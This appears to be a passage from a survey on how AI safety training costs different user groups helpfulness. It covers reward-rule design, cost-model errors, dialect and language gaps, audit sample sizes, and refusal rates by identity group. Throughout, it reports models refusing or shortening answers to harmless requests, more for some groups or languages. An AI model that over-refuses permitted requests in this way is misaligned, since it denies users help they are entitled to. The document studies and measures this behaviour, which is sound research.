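Fixed weights on reward terms need careful tuning. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a system for models that handle both text and images. Its reward adds points for safety and helpfulness and subtracts points for refusing benign requests. In early experiments that gave safety and the over-refusal penalty about equal weight, the model swung between refusing too much and complying unsafely. The final version weights safety much more heavily. The penalty applies to benign control prompts that the developers mix into training, so it would not directly protect a group whose requests are missing from those prompts.

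Meta used either a safety score or a helpfulness score as the reward for each response when training its 2023 chat models. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the reward was the safety score if the prompt was tagged for potentially unsafe topics or the response's safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. A higher safety score means a safer response, the reverse of a cost score. Meta then rescaled the rewards, which changed the distances between them but not their order.

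Two newer rules limit how far one quality can make up for another. OpenAI's method for GPT-5 multiplies the helpfulness score by the safety score (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*). *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) uses a minimum for benign prompts, so a very safe but useless response cannot earn a high reward.

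Consider a harmless prompt whose full answer has a helpfulness score of 0.9. A refusal scores 0.2 for helpfulness and 0.95 for safety. The safety model misreads the answer and gives it only 0.10. With just these two scores, the rules give the following rewards:

| Rule | Reward for the answer | Reward for the refusal | Safety score at which the answer starts to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum with equal weights | 1.00 | 1.15 | 0.25 |
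| Switch, prompt without a safety tag | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Switch, prompt with a safety tag | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Product | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Every rule in the table favours the refusal, so changing the rule does not correct a badly wrong safety score. The rules differ in how large the error must be before the refusal wins. Without a tag, errors don't matter under the switch as long as the answer's safety score stays at 0.15 or above. Just below that point, helpfulness stops counting and the answer's reward drops from 0.9 to less than 0.15. With a tag, helpfulness never counts, and even a correct safety score of 0.95 would only tie with the refusal. If the tag depends on words common in one group's harmless prompts, that group could lose help throughout training.

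Meta reported that 89% of the responses below the 0.15 threshold in its safety test set were unsafe (precision), and that 55% of all unsafe responses fell below it (recall). Precision falls when unsafe responses are rarer. If half of the test responses were unsafe, these figures imply that the threshold flagged about 7% of the safe ones. At the same rates, in a set with only 5% unsafe responses, about 70% of the flagged responses would be safe.

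The product rule has stronger experimental support. Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The version trained with the product rule was safer on requests that could serve harmless or harmful purposes, and more helpful when its responses were safe. Its training also rewarded refusals that offered useful alternatives, so the multiplication may not account for the whole gain. The researchers broke down the results by the apparent intent of the prompt, so the results do not show whether different groups of users gained equally.

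### When scores follow wording

Alarming words can raise a cost score even when the response is harmless. In an example from *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock. The response advises calling a locksmith, yet the Safe RLHF cost model scored it as unsafe. The model also gave a high cost score to a refusal that described social engineering as "dangerous and unethical".

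In a test of 1,000 responses, the Safe RLHF cost model classified only 94 as safe, and human reviewers agreed with 86 of those judgements. A replacement model, trained on 2,500 examples labelled simply as safe or unsafe, classified 786 as safe, and the reviewers agreed with 714. The older model therefore rejected at least 628 responses that the reviewers considered safe. On XSTest, a benchmark that includes harmless prompts with alarming words, the older model scored 0.07, the replacement 0.91 and the human verdict 0.89.

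Not all of these errors lead to over-refusal. On XSTest, human reviewers counted 179 correct refusals and the older cost model counted only 14, so it often penalised refusals as well as answers. A group loses more help when answers to its questions need penalised words that a refusal can leave out.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* also argues that too many comparisons can lead a cost model to score a safe response as unsafe. Five responses to a prompt produce ten comparisons but only five safety labels. In the paper's toy calculation, one very safe response has a fixed cost of −0.9, and a second safe response is always judged worse than the first. With two comparisons for every label, the best-fitting cost for the second response is about +0.1, which counts as unsafe.

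The calculation depends on keeping the first response's cost fixed at −0.9. If that cost could also fall, both responses could stay below zero. With only two responses, there is one comparison for every two labels, and the same equation gives the second response a cost of about −1.0. The example shows a possible conflict in the training objective, but the trigger words are better evidence of what went wrong in practice.

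Dialect can also affect reward models. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, also known as African American Vernacular English. They translated 1,843 prompts and their paired responses from mainstream English into the dialect, using rules that its speakers had checked. All 17 models were less accurate at picking the better response after translation, by an average of 4 percentage points. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them.

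Some errors were too cautious and others too permissive. With the dialect versions, one model gave the better score to a refusal when a user asked where to have a sick dog put down, and another gave it to a response that revealed a partner's phone PIN.

The models also gave lower scores to the translated responses, but results for human-written text were mixed. Six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African American Language higher and two showed no clear difference. Much of the human-written text came from social media, and the researchers scored it without a prompt, so neither test fully represents real conversations. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) also found mixed results. Reward models scored isolated words from the dialect higher than their standard counterparts, but in full reasoning problems the dialect penalty varied with the task and the model.

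If a reward model lowers the score of every response in African American Language by the same amount, the ranking among those responses stays the same. But when a language model can also reply in mainstream English, the lower scores encourage it to do so. All 17 reward models in *Rejected Dialects* favoured mainstream English replies, even when the prompt was in African American Language. This may suit some speakers. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

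Safety filters, which do much the same job as cost models, can be even less consistent. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) translated image requests into five English dialects. One filter wrongly flagged 15.6% of the benign requests in standard American English, 32.4% in African American Vernacular English and 43.8% in Chicano English, but only about 8% in Jamaican English. Another filter, from OpenAI, missed more of the harmful requests in Jamaican and African American English. Random typing errors that changed the text's numerical representation by a similar amount did not explain the differences, which suggests that the dialect features themselves caused them.

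### Which errors more data can repair

Better data can fix some of these errors. Kim and colleagues removed the dialect penalty by retraining the first type of filter on equal shares of all six varieties of English, without increasing the total amount of data. The replacement cost model in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* also greatly reduced trigger-word errors with a small set of labels. Because both the data and the training objective changed, the comparison does not show which mattered more.

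More preference data in African American Language may only partly correct reward models' bias against it. Mire and colleagues found that the dialect was rare in the data used to train reward models, but warned that deeper biases from pretraining could remain. Yang's results support this concern. Standard English and dialect versions of the same problem pushed a model's parameters in less similar directions than two unrelated documents in standard English did. A reward model built on such a language model may therefore be biased before it is trained on any human comparisons.

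When groups really disagree, collecting more comparisons from the minority does not resolve the disagreement, because it moves the pooled average towards the minority's preferences and away from the majority's. In the simulated test, going from a 10:1 to a 1:1 mix raised accuracy for the minority by 28 points and lowered it for the majority by 5. Setting the mix still means choosing between the groups, though this trade may be a good one.

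Pooled data may not show that groups disagree. *Position*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, argues that no number of pooled comparisons can identify conflicting groups and their preferences. In the earlier example, A won 73% of comparisons because a majority and a minority disagreed, but the result would be the same if everyone preferred A 73% of the time. Recording which annotator made each choice provides the missing information. With these records, Chakraborty and colleagues' clustering method sorted all their simulated users into the right groups after four rounds.

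Annotators also make mistakes, which can look like minority preferences. Oh and colleagues tried giving less weight to comparisons in which a country's participants strongly contradicted the general-purpose reward model, because such choices are more likely to be errors. Used alone, this weighting reduced accuracy from 27.4% to 18.2% on the comparisons that set each country apart. They did not consider higher accuracy on those comparisons always better, since it could reflect a skewed model. A developer could instead ask several members of the group to judge the same pair again. If they keep making the same unusual choice, random error is unlikely.

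## Measuring the helpfulness each group loses to safety training

Errors in reward and cost models matter to users only if they change the answers users get. To measure that change, an auditor has to separate the effect of safety training from everything else that makes a model more useful to some people than to others. For example, a model may write poor Thai because its developers had little Thai text to train it on.

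Yoon and colleagues designed a test that makes this separation and used it to compare four open models in six languages. Their study illustrates what an audit involves and how carefully its results need to be interpreted.

### Choosing groups, prompts and a comparison model

An auditor should choose the groups before looking at any results. Someone who runs 20 independent tests at the usual 5% significance level has a 64% chance of finding at least one statistically significant gap even if no real gaps exist. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) typically tested 30 to 190 traits per model and divided the significance threshold by the number tested. It also helps to decide in advance how large a gap must be to matter. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026), an audit of a content-moderation system, counted a gap as real only if it exceeded 5 percentage points and passed a significance test.

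Defining groups more narrowly makes the results more specific but leaves fewer people in each group. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) warns that a group with very few speakers may score badly because of those individuals rather than anything the group shares. In its example, detecting a 10-point difference in error rates takes about 35 speakers per group. Yoon and colleagues defined their groups by language: English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai.

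The next step is to collect prompts that are harmless, so that a full answer is the right one, but close enough to harmful requests to trigger the model's safety training. Yoon and colleagues drew 100 prompts each from XSTest, OR-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, three collections of harmless prompts that look unsafe. GPT-4o translated them, giving 300 prompts in each of six languages, or 1,800 in total.

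Models differ widely in how often they refuse requests, and *PowerBench* (2026) notes that models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more safe ones. A model's overall refusal rate is therefore weak evidence about fairness. It is more useful to compare responses to matched requests, using the same questions for every group.

Templates are another way to match prompts. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, removed the harmful words from harmful requests, translated the resulting templates into up to 60 languages, and filled the gaps with harmless items such as a prop knife or a chess opening. Safety experts who spoke the languages reviewed a sample and agreed with only 65% of the "benign" labels. Some of the softened or fictional versions still read as harmful.

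Neuwinger and colleagues also used a model to check the prompts in OR-Bench, and it classified about 20% of them as harmful. An audit that includes such prompts counts correct refusals as lost helpfulness. Members of each group should therefore check the prompts before anyone runs the models.

The auditor then needs a version of the model without safety training. If both versions write equally poor Thai, that weakness doesn't affect the difference between them. Developers rarely release such versions, so Yoon and colleagues used public copies of the four models with refusal behaviour removed. A developer auditing its own model could instead train a second copy without the safety data.

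Finally, the auditor scores both refusals and the quality of the answers. GPT-5-mini compared the two versions' answers to each prompt on a five-point scale, from a clear win for one to a clear win for the other. It judged every pair twice, with the order reversed, because judges can favour whichever answer comes first. These comparisons give the Safety Cost for each language. To compare a language L with English, Yoon and colleagues take the difference:

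Marginal Safety Cost(L) = Safety Cost(L) − Safety Cost(English)

A Safety Cost of 50% means neither version is more helpful overall. A positive marginal cost means speakers of the language lose more helpfulness than English speakers do.

### How many prompts a small group needs

Suppose an auditor tests n separate prompts from each of two groups, and both groups have a true rate of p. The 95% margin of error on the difference between their measured rates is

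margin = 1.96 · √(2p(1 − p)/n)

With 100 prompts per group and rates near 50%, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two groups is about 14 points. Measured rates of 45% and 55% could easily come from two groups that the model treats identically. Narrowing the margin to 5 points takes about 770 prompts per group. If a group writes 0.5% of real traffic, an auditor sampling that traffic at random needs about 154,000 prompts to collect 770 from the group.

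| Margin of error on the difference | Prompts per group | Random prompts if the group writes 5% of traffic | Random prompts if the group writes 0.5% of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 points | 100 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| 10 points | 190 | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 5 points | 770 | 15,400 | 154,000 |
| 3 points | 2,130 | 42,600 | 426,000 |

Even with 770 prompts per group, a true difference of 5 points would reach statistical significance only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 1,570 prompts per group, which means sampling about 314,000 random prompts to find enough from the 0.5% group. Testing 20 groups with a stricter threshold to match takes even more. Most everyday prompts are far from the safety boundary, so a random sample would contain few relevant ones. Writing or translating prompts for the group takes much less work, but it does not show how often the problem occurs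 in real use.

Many audits are too small to show whether groups are treated equally. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) used 50 harmless prompts to test whether translating parts of a prompt changed how often models refused. The estimated effects ranged from −8 to +6 points, and none was distinguishable from zero. In *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, the system wrongly flagged harmless items without an identifiable language 8 points more often than English ones. There were only 12 such items, so one item could change the rate by 8 points. In a simulation, the test had about an 11% chance of detecting a gap of that size, so a non-significant result from such a test is not evidence of equal treatment.

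A model that refuses none of a group's 100 harmless prompts could still have a true refusal rate of nearly 4%. This estimate uses the same calculation as *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), in which a model that refused all 100 test prompts had a 95% interval of 96% to 100% for its true refusal rate.

An auditor needs fewer prompts when they are matched. When two models answer the same questions, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the difference on each question instead of comparing the two averages. The same applies when one model answers the same question in two languages. If the paired results have a correlation of 0.5, the auditor needs about 385 prompts per language for a 5-point margin, instead of 770.

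Asking each question several times also helps, because a model's answers vary. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

However, translations of one question are not independent evidence about a model's overall performance. Miller calculated the standard error for a maths test with 250 questions in ten languages. Treating all 2,500 items as independent gave 0.86 points, but the correct figure was 1.62. Similarly, the 1,800 prompts in the study by Yoon and colleagues are 300 questions in six languages. Comparing two languages with 300 prompts in each gives a margin of error of up to 8 points, or somewhat less if the paired results are correlated.

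### Safety Cost in six languages

The averages below combine the three prompt collections. The Qwen3 figures are from the mode where the model answers without first writing out its reasoning.

| Language | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.1% | 28.4% | 17.5% | 57.4% |
| Chinese | 44.1% | 34.0% | 33.6% | 55.6% |
| Vietnamese | 51.9% | 40.0% | 37.6% | 47.0% |
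| Arabic | 54.7% | 41.4% | 36.9% | 44.1% |
| Korean | 53.9% | 40.6% | 37.6% | 43.8% |
| Thai | 48.9% | 40.9% | 38.6% | 45.0% |
| Average difference from English, in points | +0.6 | +10.9 | +19.3 | −10.3 |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that speakers of other languages consistently have a higher Safety Cost than English speakers. The figures support this for Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5, where all the gaps are well above 8 points except the one for Chinese on Qwen2.5, which is 5.6. All five of Llama's gaps are small enough to be due to chance, and on Qwen3 English speakers have the highest Safety Cost. An appendix adds Ukrainian and French. French has the highest Safety Cost of any language on Llama, at 60.4%, although developers have plenty of French text to train on.

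Differences in Safety Cost between languages are more informative than the Safety Cost in any one language. Gemma's Safety Cost of 17.5% in English means that the safety-trained model won 82.5% of the comparisons, but safety training probably did not improve its answers that much. Removing the refusal behaviour may have damaged the comparison model, which averaged 62.2 on a set of general ability tests, against 66.0 for the original model.

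Yoon and colleagues also measured how many unsafe answers safety training prevents, using 315 harmful prompts per language. They call it a double penalty when safety training prevents fewer unsafe answers in a language than in English and also reduces helpfulness more. By their figures, this happened in nine of the 20 combinations of model and non-English language. Vietnamese speakers faced it on Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma; Arabic and Korean speakers on Llama and Gemma; Chinese speakers on Gemma; and Thai speakers on Qwen2.5.

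The evidence for a double penalty is weaker than that count implies, because no model clearly shows both losses at once. On Llama, 16.2% of the answers in Vietnamese and 15.2% in Arabic were unsafe, compared with 7.9% in English. Those differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but the extra Safety Cost was only 1.8 points for Vietnamese and 4.6 for Arabic. On Gemma, the extra Safety Cost was about 20 points for both languages, but 8.3% of the answers in each were unsafe, compared with 5.4% in English, a difference of nine prompts out of 315.

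Whether Thai speakers appear less protected than English speakers depends on the measure. Safety training lowered Qwen2.5's unsafe rate by 56.8 points in Thai and 59.4 in English. The finished model gave unsafe answers to 3.2% of the Thai prompts and 6.7% of the English ones. Its unsafe rate was lower in Thai despite the smaller improvement because the comparison model was already less unsafe in Thai. An auditor should therefore report both the improvement and the finished model's unsafe rate.

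### Losses that refusals do not explain

Refusals account for much of the Safety Cost on OR-Bench-Hard, whose prompts are closest to the safety boundary. Gemma's refusal rate was 22 percentage points higher than its comparison model's in English and 53 points higher in Vietnamese. The Safety Cost on those prompts was 24% in English and 54% in Vietnamese.

On XSTest, refusals and Safety Cost can rank groups in opposite orders. The Safety Cost was 38.2% in Korean and 21.0% in English, but Gemma's refusal rate exceeded the comparison model's by 11 points in Korean and 14 points in English. The Korean answers must therefore have lost quality in ways other than refusals. An auditor who counted only refusals would conclude that Korean speakers lost slightly less than English speakers.

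To find out how, Yoon and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to classify the judge's reasons for preferring one answer in the pairs where both versions had answered. The most common reasons were that the preferred answer gave more usable steps and examples or covered more of the question, followed by accuracy and clear structure. The pattern was similar across languages and models.

One example is a request for ways to test security cameras. The safety-trained Qwen2.5 listed 10 sensible checks. The comparison model listed 14, including the camera's movement and its connection to alarms, and the judge slightly preferred that answer. A user who saw only the shorter list would have no reason to think anything was missing. A single pair of answers could differ by chance, so the measure needs hundreds of pairs.

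### Checking the judge and the comparison model

Three native speakers, one each of English, Korean and Chinese, judged nearly 100 pairs of answers each without seeing GPT-5-mini's decisions. They could choose either answer or call a tie. The table compares their choices with GPT-5-mini's. Cohen's κ measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

| Language | Pairs | Same verdict | Cohen's κ | Same winner when neither called a tie |
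|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 98 | 77.6% | 0.657 | 93.0% |
| Korean | 98 | 76.5% | 0.627 | 87.8% |
| Chinese | 96 | 77.1% | 0.646 | 89.6% |

Most disagreements were about whether a pair was a tie. The person and the judge picked opposite winners in only 20 of the 292 pairs. This is good evidence that the judge works about equally well in these three languages, although one person cannot represent all speakers of a language. No native speakers checked the judge in Vietnamese, Arabic or Thai.

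When GPT-5.2 judged a subset of the pairs from Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma, the average gap from English was 10.5 points for Korean (12.7 under GPT-5-mini), 7.9 for Thai (9.6) and 4.0 for Chinese (4.2). Translating the answers, including those in Thai, back into English before judging them barely changed the average Safety Cost.

Differences in answer length explain part of the gaps. In English, a typical answer from Gemma's comparison model was 71% as long as the safety-trained model's, but in the other languages it was 94% to 107% as long. If the judge favours longer answers, this would make the Safety Cost look too low in English. When Yoon and colleagues kept only pairs of similar length, the average gap fell from 19.3 to 13.3 points for Gemma and from 10.9 to 8.0 for Qwen2.5.

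They also ran the comparison on 300 ordinary requests that should not trigger safety training. If removing the refusal behaviour had damaged the comparison models more in English than in other languages, the gaps should have appeared on these requests too. The average gap disappeared for Qwen2.5 (−0.1 points) and fell to 6.2 points for Gemma. Safety training is therefore a convincing explanation for most of the gap on both models, but perhaps a third of Gemma's gap has another cause. Chinese on Qwen2.5 is an exception, with a larger gap on ordinary requests (7.1 points) than on those near the safety boundary (5.6).

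### When English speakers lose more

The cleanest comparison in the study gives the opposite result. Yoon and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3-8B themselves, so they did not need to remove refusal behaviour from a finished model. The only difference was that one version's training data included 20,000 English safety examples in place of ordinary instructions. The Safety Cost was highest in English, at 57.9%, compared with 43.8% in Vietnamese, 41.5% in Chinese, 41.4% in Arabic and 39.5% in Thai.

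With 300 prompts per language, gaps of 14 to 18 points are unlikely to be due to chance. The released Qwen3-32B has a gap in the same direction, with a Safety Cost of 57.4% in English and an average of 47.9% in the same four other languages. However, both results come from one family of models. The experiment also excluded Korean, because the small models often wrote broken Korean.

If Yoon and colleagues are right that Qwen3's safety training has less effect outside English, a low Safety Cost in other languages indicates missing protection rather than better treatment. Their explanation is plausible for the small model but fits the released model, Qwen3-32B, less well. Qwen3-32B gave unsafe answers to 7.0% of the harmful prompts in Arabic and 6.7% in English, so protection was nearly equal, yet the Safety Cost was 13.3 points lower in Arabic. The explanation fits the Korean results better,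 since 10.2% of the answers were unsafe.

English speakers also face more refusals on many other models. Neuwinger and colleagues tested eight open models on their matched harmless prompts, and seven refused more often in English than on average across languages. Apertus-70B, for example, refused 15.2% of the prompts in English and 5.3% on average. Llama-3.3-70B was the exception, refusing 0.7% in English, 7.7% on average and 27.8% in Dutch. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none of the Swahili versions, while Gemini refused none in either language. These studies did not use comparison models, so they do not show how much of each difference came from safety training.

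Smaller language groups do not always lose the most help to safety training. English dominates the data behind most language models, but English speakers lost the most help on some of them. In the Qwen3-8B experiment, only the safety data favoured English. This suggests that a group's loss depends more on where safety training takes effect and how well it distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones than on the group's size.

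Changing the safety data can change which group loses more helpfulness. Neuwinger and colleagues gave several models further training that included safety examples in 44 languages. Olmo-3-7B's refusals of harmless prompts rose from 2.7% to 28.4% on average outside English, but stayed at 10.3% in English. Speakers of other languages also gained protection, as successful attacks outside English fell from 21.5% to 4.3%.

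This trade differed between models. On Apertus-8B, the same kind of training cut refusals in English from 20.8% to 10.2% but raised them in other languages from 10.3% to 13.4%. A further stage of DPO lowered the rate outside English to 6.3% on Apertus but only to 19.8% on Olmo. Some of these refusals may have been correct, given how often the experts disputed the benign labels.

A low refusal rate can also hide off-target or incoherent answers. *TukaBench* (2026) tested harmless prompts in English and six African languages and found no clear difference in refusals, but the models gave more of these poor answers in the African languages. Comparing them with answers from versions of the models without safety training would show whether safety training made the answers worse or the models could not interpret the prompts even without it.

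## What tests of released models show for identity groups and dialects

Yoon and colleagues could link lost helpfulness to safety training because they compared each model with a version that had no refusal behaviour. Audits of identity groups and dialects usually test only the finished model, so they can show that it treats groups differently but give less evidence about why. The main audits cover models released between 2023 and 2025, and newer systems may behave differently.

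### Harmless prompts that mention a group

Hasan and Biswas collected more than 7.1 million responses from 21 open models. Most of their evidence about groups comes from ToxiGen, which has about 251,000 statements about 13 groups, half of them toxic. On ToxiGen's benign statements, Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of those about Jewish people, its highest rate for any group, and 11.52% of those about Latino people, its next highest.

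A group's overall refusal rate can mislead if an unusually large share of its test prompts is toxic. Hasan and Biswas correct for this by recalculating the rate as if every group had the same mix of prompts:

adjusted rate(C) = Σ P(refusal | C, t) · P(t)

C is the group, t is either benign or toxic, and P(t) is the share of that type in the whole collection. Δ is the raw rate minus the adjusted rate. Suppose a model refuses 10% of the benign prompts about a group and 60% of the toxic ones. If half of the prompts in the whole collection are toxic, the adjusted rate is 35%. If 52% of this group's prompts are toxic, the raw rate is 36%, so Δ is 1 point, which comes from the test set's mix of prompts rather than from the model.

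The correction is small on ToxiGen, where the largest Δ for any group is 1.16 points, for physical disability on Llama-3-8B. In one place Hasan and Biswas describe a positive Δ as a sign that a model over-protects a group, but their formula doesn't support that reading. Δ is −0.53 for Jewish people on Llama-3.1-8B, although the model refused benign statements about them more often than about any other group. An auditor should compare the adjusted rates, or the rates on benign prompts alone, rather than Δ.

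The 16.32% figure covers only benign prompts, so the mix of toxic and benign prompts cannot explain it. However, ToxiGen contains different statements about each group, and the benign ones about Jewish people may be closer to the safety boundary than those about other groups.

### Requests to clean up hate speech

Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked nine models to remove the toxicity from about 47,000 hateful or offensive English posts while keeping their meaning. Although this task is harmless, the models refused between 2.7% and 32.5% of the requests, depending on the model and the dataset. These refusals include responses that did the task but added moral advice.

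To compare groups, Im and colleagues measured the ratio of each category's refusal rate to the overall refusal rate. The average ratio was 1.63 for posts about nationality, 1.49 for religion and 1.36 for political ideology, but 0.99 for ability and 0.81 for gender and sex. If a model refused 10% of all posts, a ratio of 1.63 would mean it refused 16.3% of those about nationality.

The models also tended to refuse the more toxic posts, and the ratios do not adjust for this. Suppose a model refuses 5% of mildly toxic posts and 20% of highly toxic ones, whoever the target is. If a quarter of all posts are highly toxic, it refuses 8.75% overall. If half of the posts about nationality are highly toxic, it refuses 12.5% of those, which gives a ratio of 1.43 even though the model is not sensitive to nationality. The kind of correction that Hasan and Biswas used could separate the effect of toxicity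 from the effect of the target group.

The ranking of categories also changed with the language of the posts. Race and ethnicity had the highest ratio in German, and religion had a fairly low one in Chinese.

### Names without identity words

*From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms* (Chehbouni, Roshan and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a name alone can trigger a refusal. The researchers started with stereotypes from ToxiGen, a dataset Meta had used to check Llama 2 for toxicity. They turned each stereotype into a harmless unfinished sentence, such as one about a person getting into a plane, and inserted names associated with different groups. Each model completed 1,792 of these prompts three times, and two people labelled every response.

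The 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions of Llama 2 refused 22%, 27% and 40% of the prompts with Muslim names, and 2%, 4% and 26% of those with names common among White Americans. The gap was smallest in the largest model, but only because refusals rose more for White names than for Muslim names.

Chehbouni and colleagues separately counted refusals that themselves introduced a stereotype. These made up another 10% of the largest model's responses to Muslim names and 6% of its responses to White names. For example, when a prompt said that Mohammed had signed up his children for something, the model declined to suggest activities that might promote violence. When the name was John, it suggested an art class. A toxicity classifier rated every response in the study as non-toxic, so an automated toxicity check would have missed these refusals.

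Refusals also varied between names from the same group, with Mohammed, Khadija and Fatima leading to more refusals than Shaheen and Jafar. An audit that uses one or two names per group may therefore measure how a model reacts to those names rather than to the group.

The earlier Llama 1 refused none of the prompts, but 6% of its responses contained a harmful association. This suggests that the stereotypes came from earlier training and that safety training turned some into refusals. The evidence is indirect because Llama 1 was not a chat model and received its prompts in a different format.

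### Uneven protection against harmful requests

Refusing a harmful request is correct, so a low refusal rate on such requests means weak protection. In *Safety Is Not Universal*, Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026) wrote 43,961 prompts that disguise requests for hateful content about 16 groups. They used about 2,000 prompts per group in each language, English or Portuguese, and tested 14 models. Three models, one of them also among the 14, classified each response as safe or unsafe by majority vote. The vote agreed with human annotators in 90.5% of a set of test cases.

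The defence rate, the share of responses that the judges considered safe, differed by up to 42 percentage points between groups within a single model. In English, it was on average 12.3 points above the overall mean for attacks on Black people, 6.5 points above for LGBTQ people and 4.9 points above for Muslims. It was 3.4 points below for women and 8.1 points below for disabled people.

Chance does not explain gaps this large, since the 95% margin of error for a group on one model was at most about 2.5 points. Defence rates varied even more with how a prompt disguised its request, averaging from 7% to 39%, but Brito and colleagues used the same mix of disguises for every group. The underlying hateful statements did differ between groups, so some groups may have had more blatant ones, which are easier for a model to recognise.

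Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) avoided this problem in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* by changing only the name of the group. They inserted each of 41 group names into 800 harmful requests and sent the resulting 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. Among nationalities, the models refused most often when the target was Mexican and least often when it was American, Canadian or French. They also refused more often when the target was transgender people than when it was men or women, although the gender differences on GPT-4o were not statistically significant. When a request combined a group that had a high refusal rate with one that had a lower rate, the refusal rate was usually close to the higher of the two.

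These results make it unlikely that different wording explains all the gaps that Brito and colleagues found. But Khorramrouz and Levy did not test disability, where Brito and colleagues found the weakest protection. Hasan and Biswas also conclude that models protect disabled people less, but their results by group clearly support this for only one model, Airavata. For example, DeepSeek-R1-7B gave harmful answers to 0.05% of the toxic prompts about mental disability, its lowest rate for any group, compared with 0.59% of the toxic prompts about Jewish people.

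### Larger models and targeted training

Larger models generally resisted more of the attacks but protected groups less evenly. The average defence rate rose from 2% for the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to 16% for the 32-billion-parameter version, while the standard deviation across groups rose from 0.4 to 6.2 points. The larger version resisted 31% of the attacks on Black people, but only 7% of those on people with mental disabilities and 8% of those on people with physical disabilities.

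Some of this increase was unavoidable, because resistance rates can't differ much between groups when a model resists only 2% of attacks. But the spread also grew from about a fifth of the average to nearly two-fifths. The larger model protected disabled people somewhat better than the smaller one did, but they gained much less than other groups.

Larger models do not always protect groups better or more evenly. Llama-3.2-1B resisted 36% of the attacks, more than twice as many as Qwen3-32B, and its resistance varied slightly less across groups, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points.

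Brito and colleagues then used DPO to train a Llama model of about 1 billion parameters to resist the attacks. In each training pair, the preferred response was a refusal written by Gemini and the rejected one was a harmful answer from the Llama model itself. They left every prompt about Native Americans out of the training data and tested the trained model on those prompts. The model's defence rate for the group rose from 32% before training to 73% after.

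This shows that training examples about some groups can protect others. It is weaker evidence that the model learned a general idea of harm, because the prompts about Native Americans used the same kinds of disguise as the training prompts. In a second experiment, Brito and colleagues instead left one kind of disguise out of training. The defence rate against that disguise still rose from 6% to 39%, so the model did not simply memorise particular disguises.

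Neither experiment included harmless prompts. A model that refused every request about any group would have a perfect defence rate, so the gains may have come with more over-refusal. The filing-cabinet experiment, in which training on refusals alone made a model refuse harmless requests, shows that the risk is realistic.

### Stating an identity and writing in a dialect

People rarely state their race when they ask a question, but their wording may suggest it. *Dialect vs Demographics* compares how models respond to stated identity and to dialect. The models had to complete sentence fragments from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. In some prompts, the user first stated a race or nationality, a gender and a job. Other prompts stated no identity but gave the instruction in standard English, African American Vernacular English or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore.

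Qwen-3-VL-8B refused nothing. Gemma-3-12B gave these results on 2,201 fragments per condition:

| User's identity or dialect | Share refused | Explicit refusals | Other failures to complete the fragment |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that he is Black | 28.9% | 7 | 630 |
| States that he is White | 20.7% | 15 | 440 |
| States that he is Singaporean | 18.8% | 6 | 408 |
| No identity, standard English | 4.5% | 5 | 95 |
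| No identity, African American Vernacular English | 5.4% | 3 | 116 |
| No identity, Singlish | 0.8% | 2 | 16 |

Most of the increase came from introducing the user at all. An introduction that said the user was White raised the rate by 16 points over no introduction, and changing "White" to "Black" added another 8. Only the 8-point difference isolates race, because the introductions also gave a gender and a job.

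The paper concludes that dialect bypasses the model's safety behaviour, but that conclusion depends on comparing dialect prompts with prompts that state an identity. The model refused Singlish prompts less often than standard English prompts with no introduction. Its refusal rate for African American Vernacular English was 0.9 points higher than for those standard English prompts, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

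It is also unclear how much of this behaviour comes from safety training. About 98% of the refusals were responses such as asking for the full prompt, which is a natural reaction to an unfinished sentence. These responses still leave the user without an answer, so the increase for Black users is a difference in service. But explicit refusals were rare, and the model gave more of them to users who said they were White than to those who said they were Black.

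The dialect results also rest on only one instruction sentence per dialect, and native speakers did not write these sentences. Testing each sentence with thousands of fragments gives a precise estimate of that sentence's effect, but it does not show how the model would respond to other sentences in the same dialect. Testing many instructions written by different speakers would show this.

### The same group in different tests

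The studies agree that finished models treat groups unevenly, but they do not produce one ranking of groups:

| Group | Harmless requests | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Muslims | Llama 2 refused Muslim names most (Chehbouni and colleagues) | Better protected than average (Brito and colleagues) |
| Disabled people | Refused about as often as average when models cleaned up hate speech (Im and colleagues) | Least protected (Brito and colleagues) |
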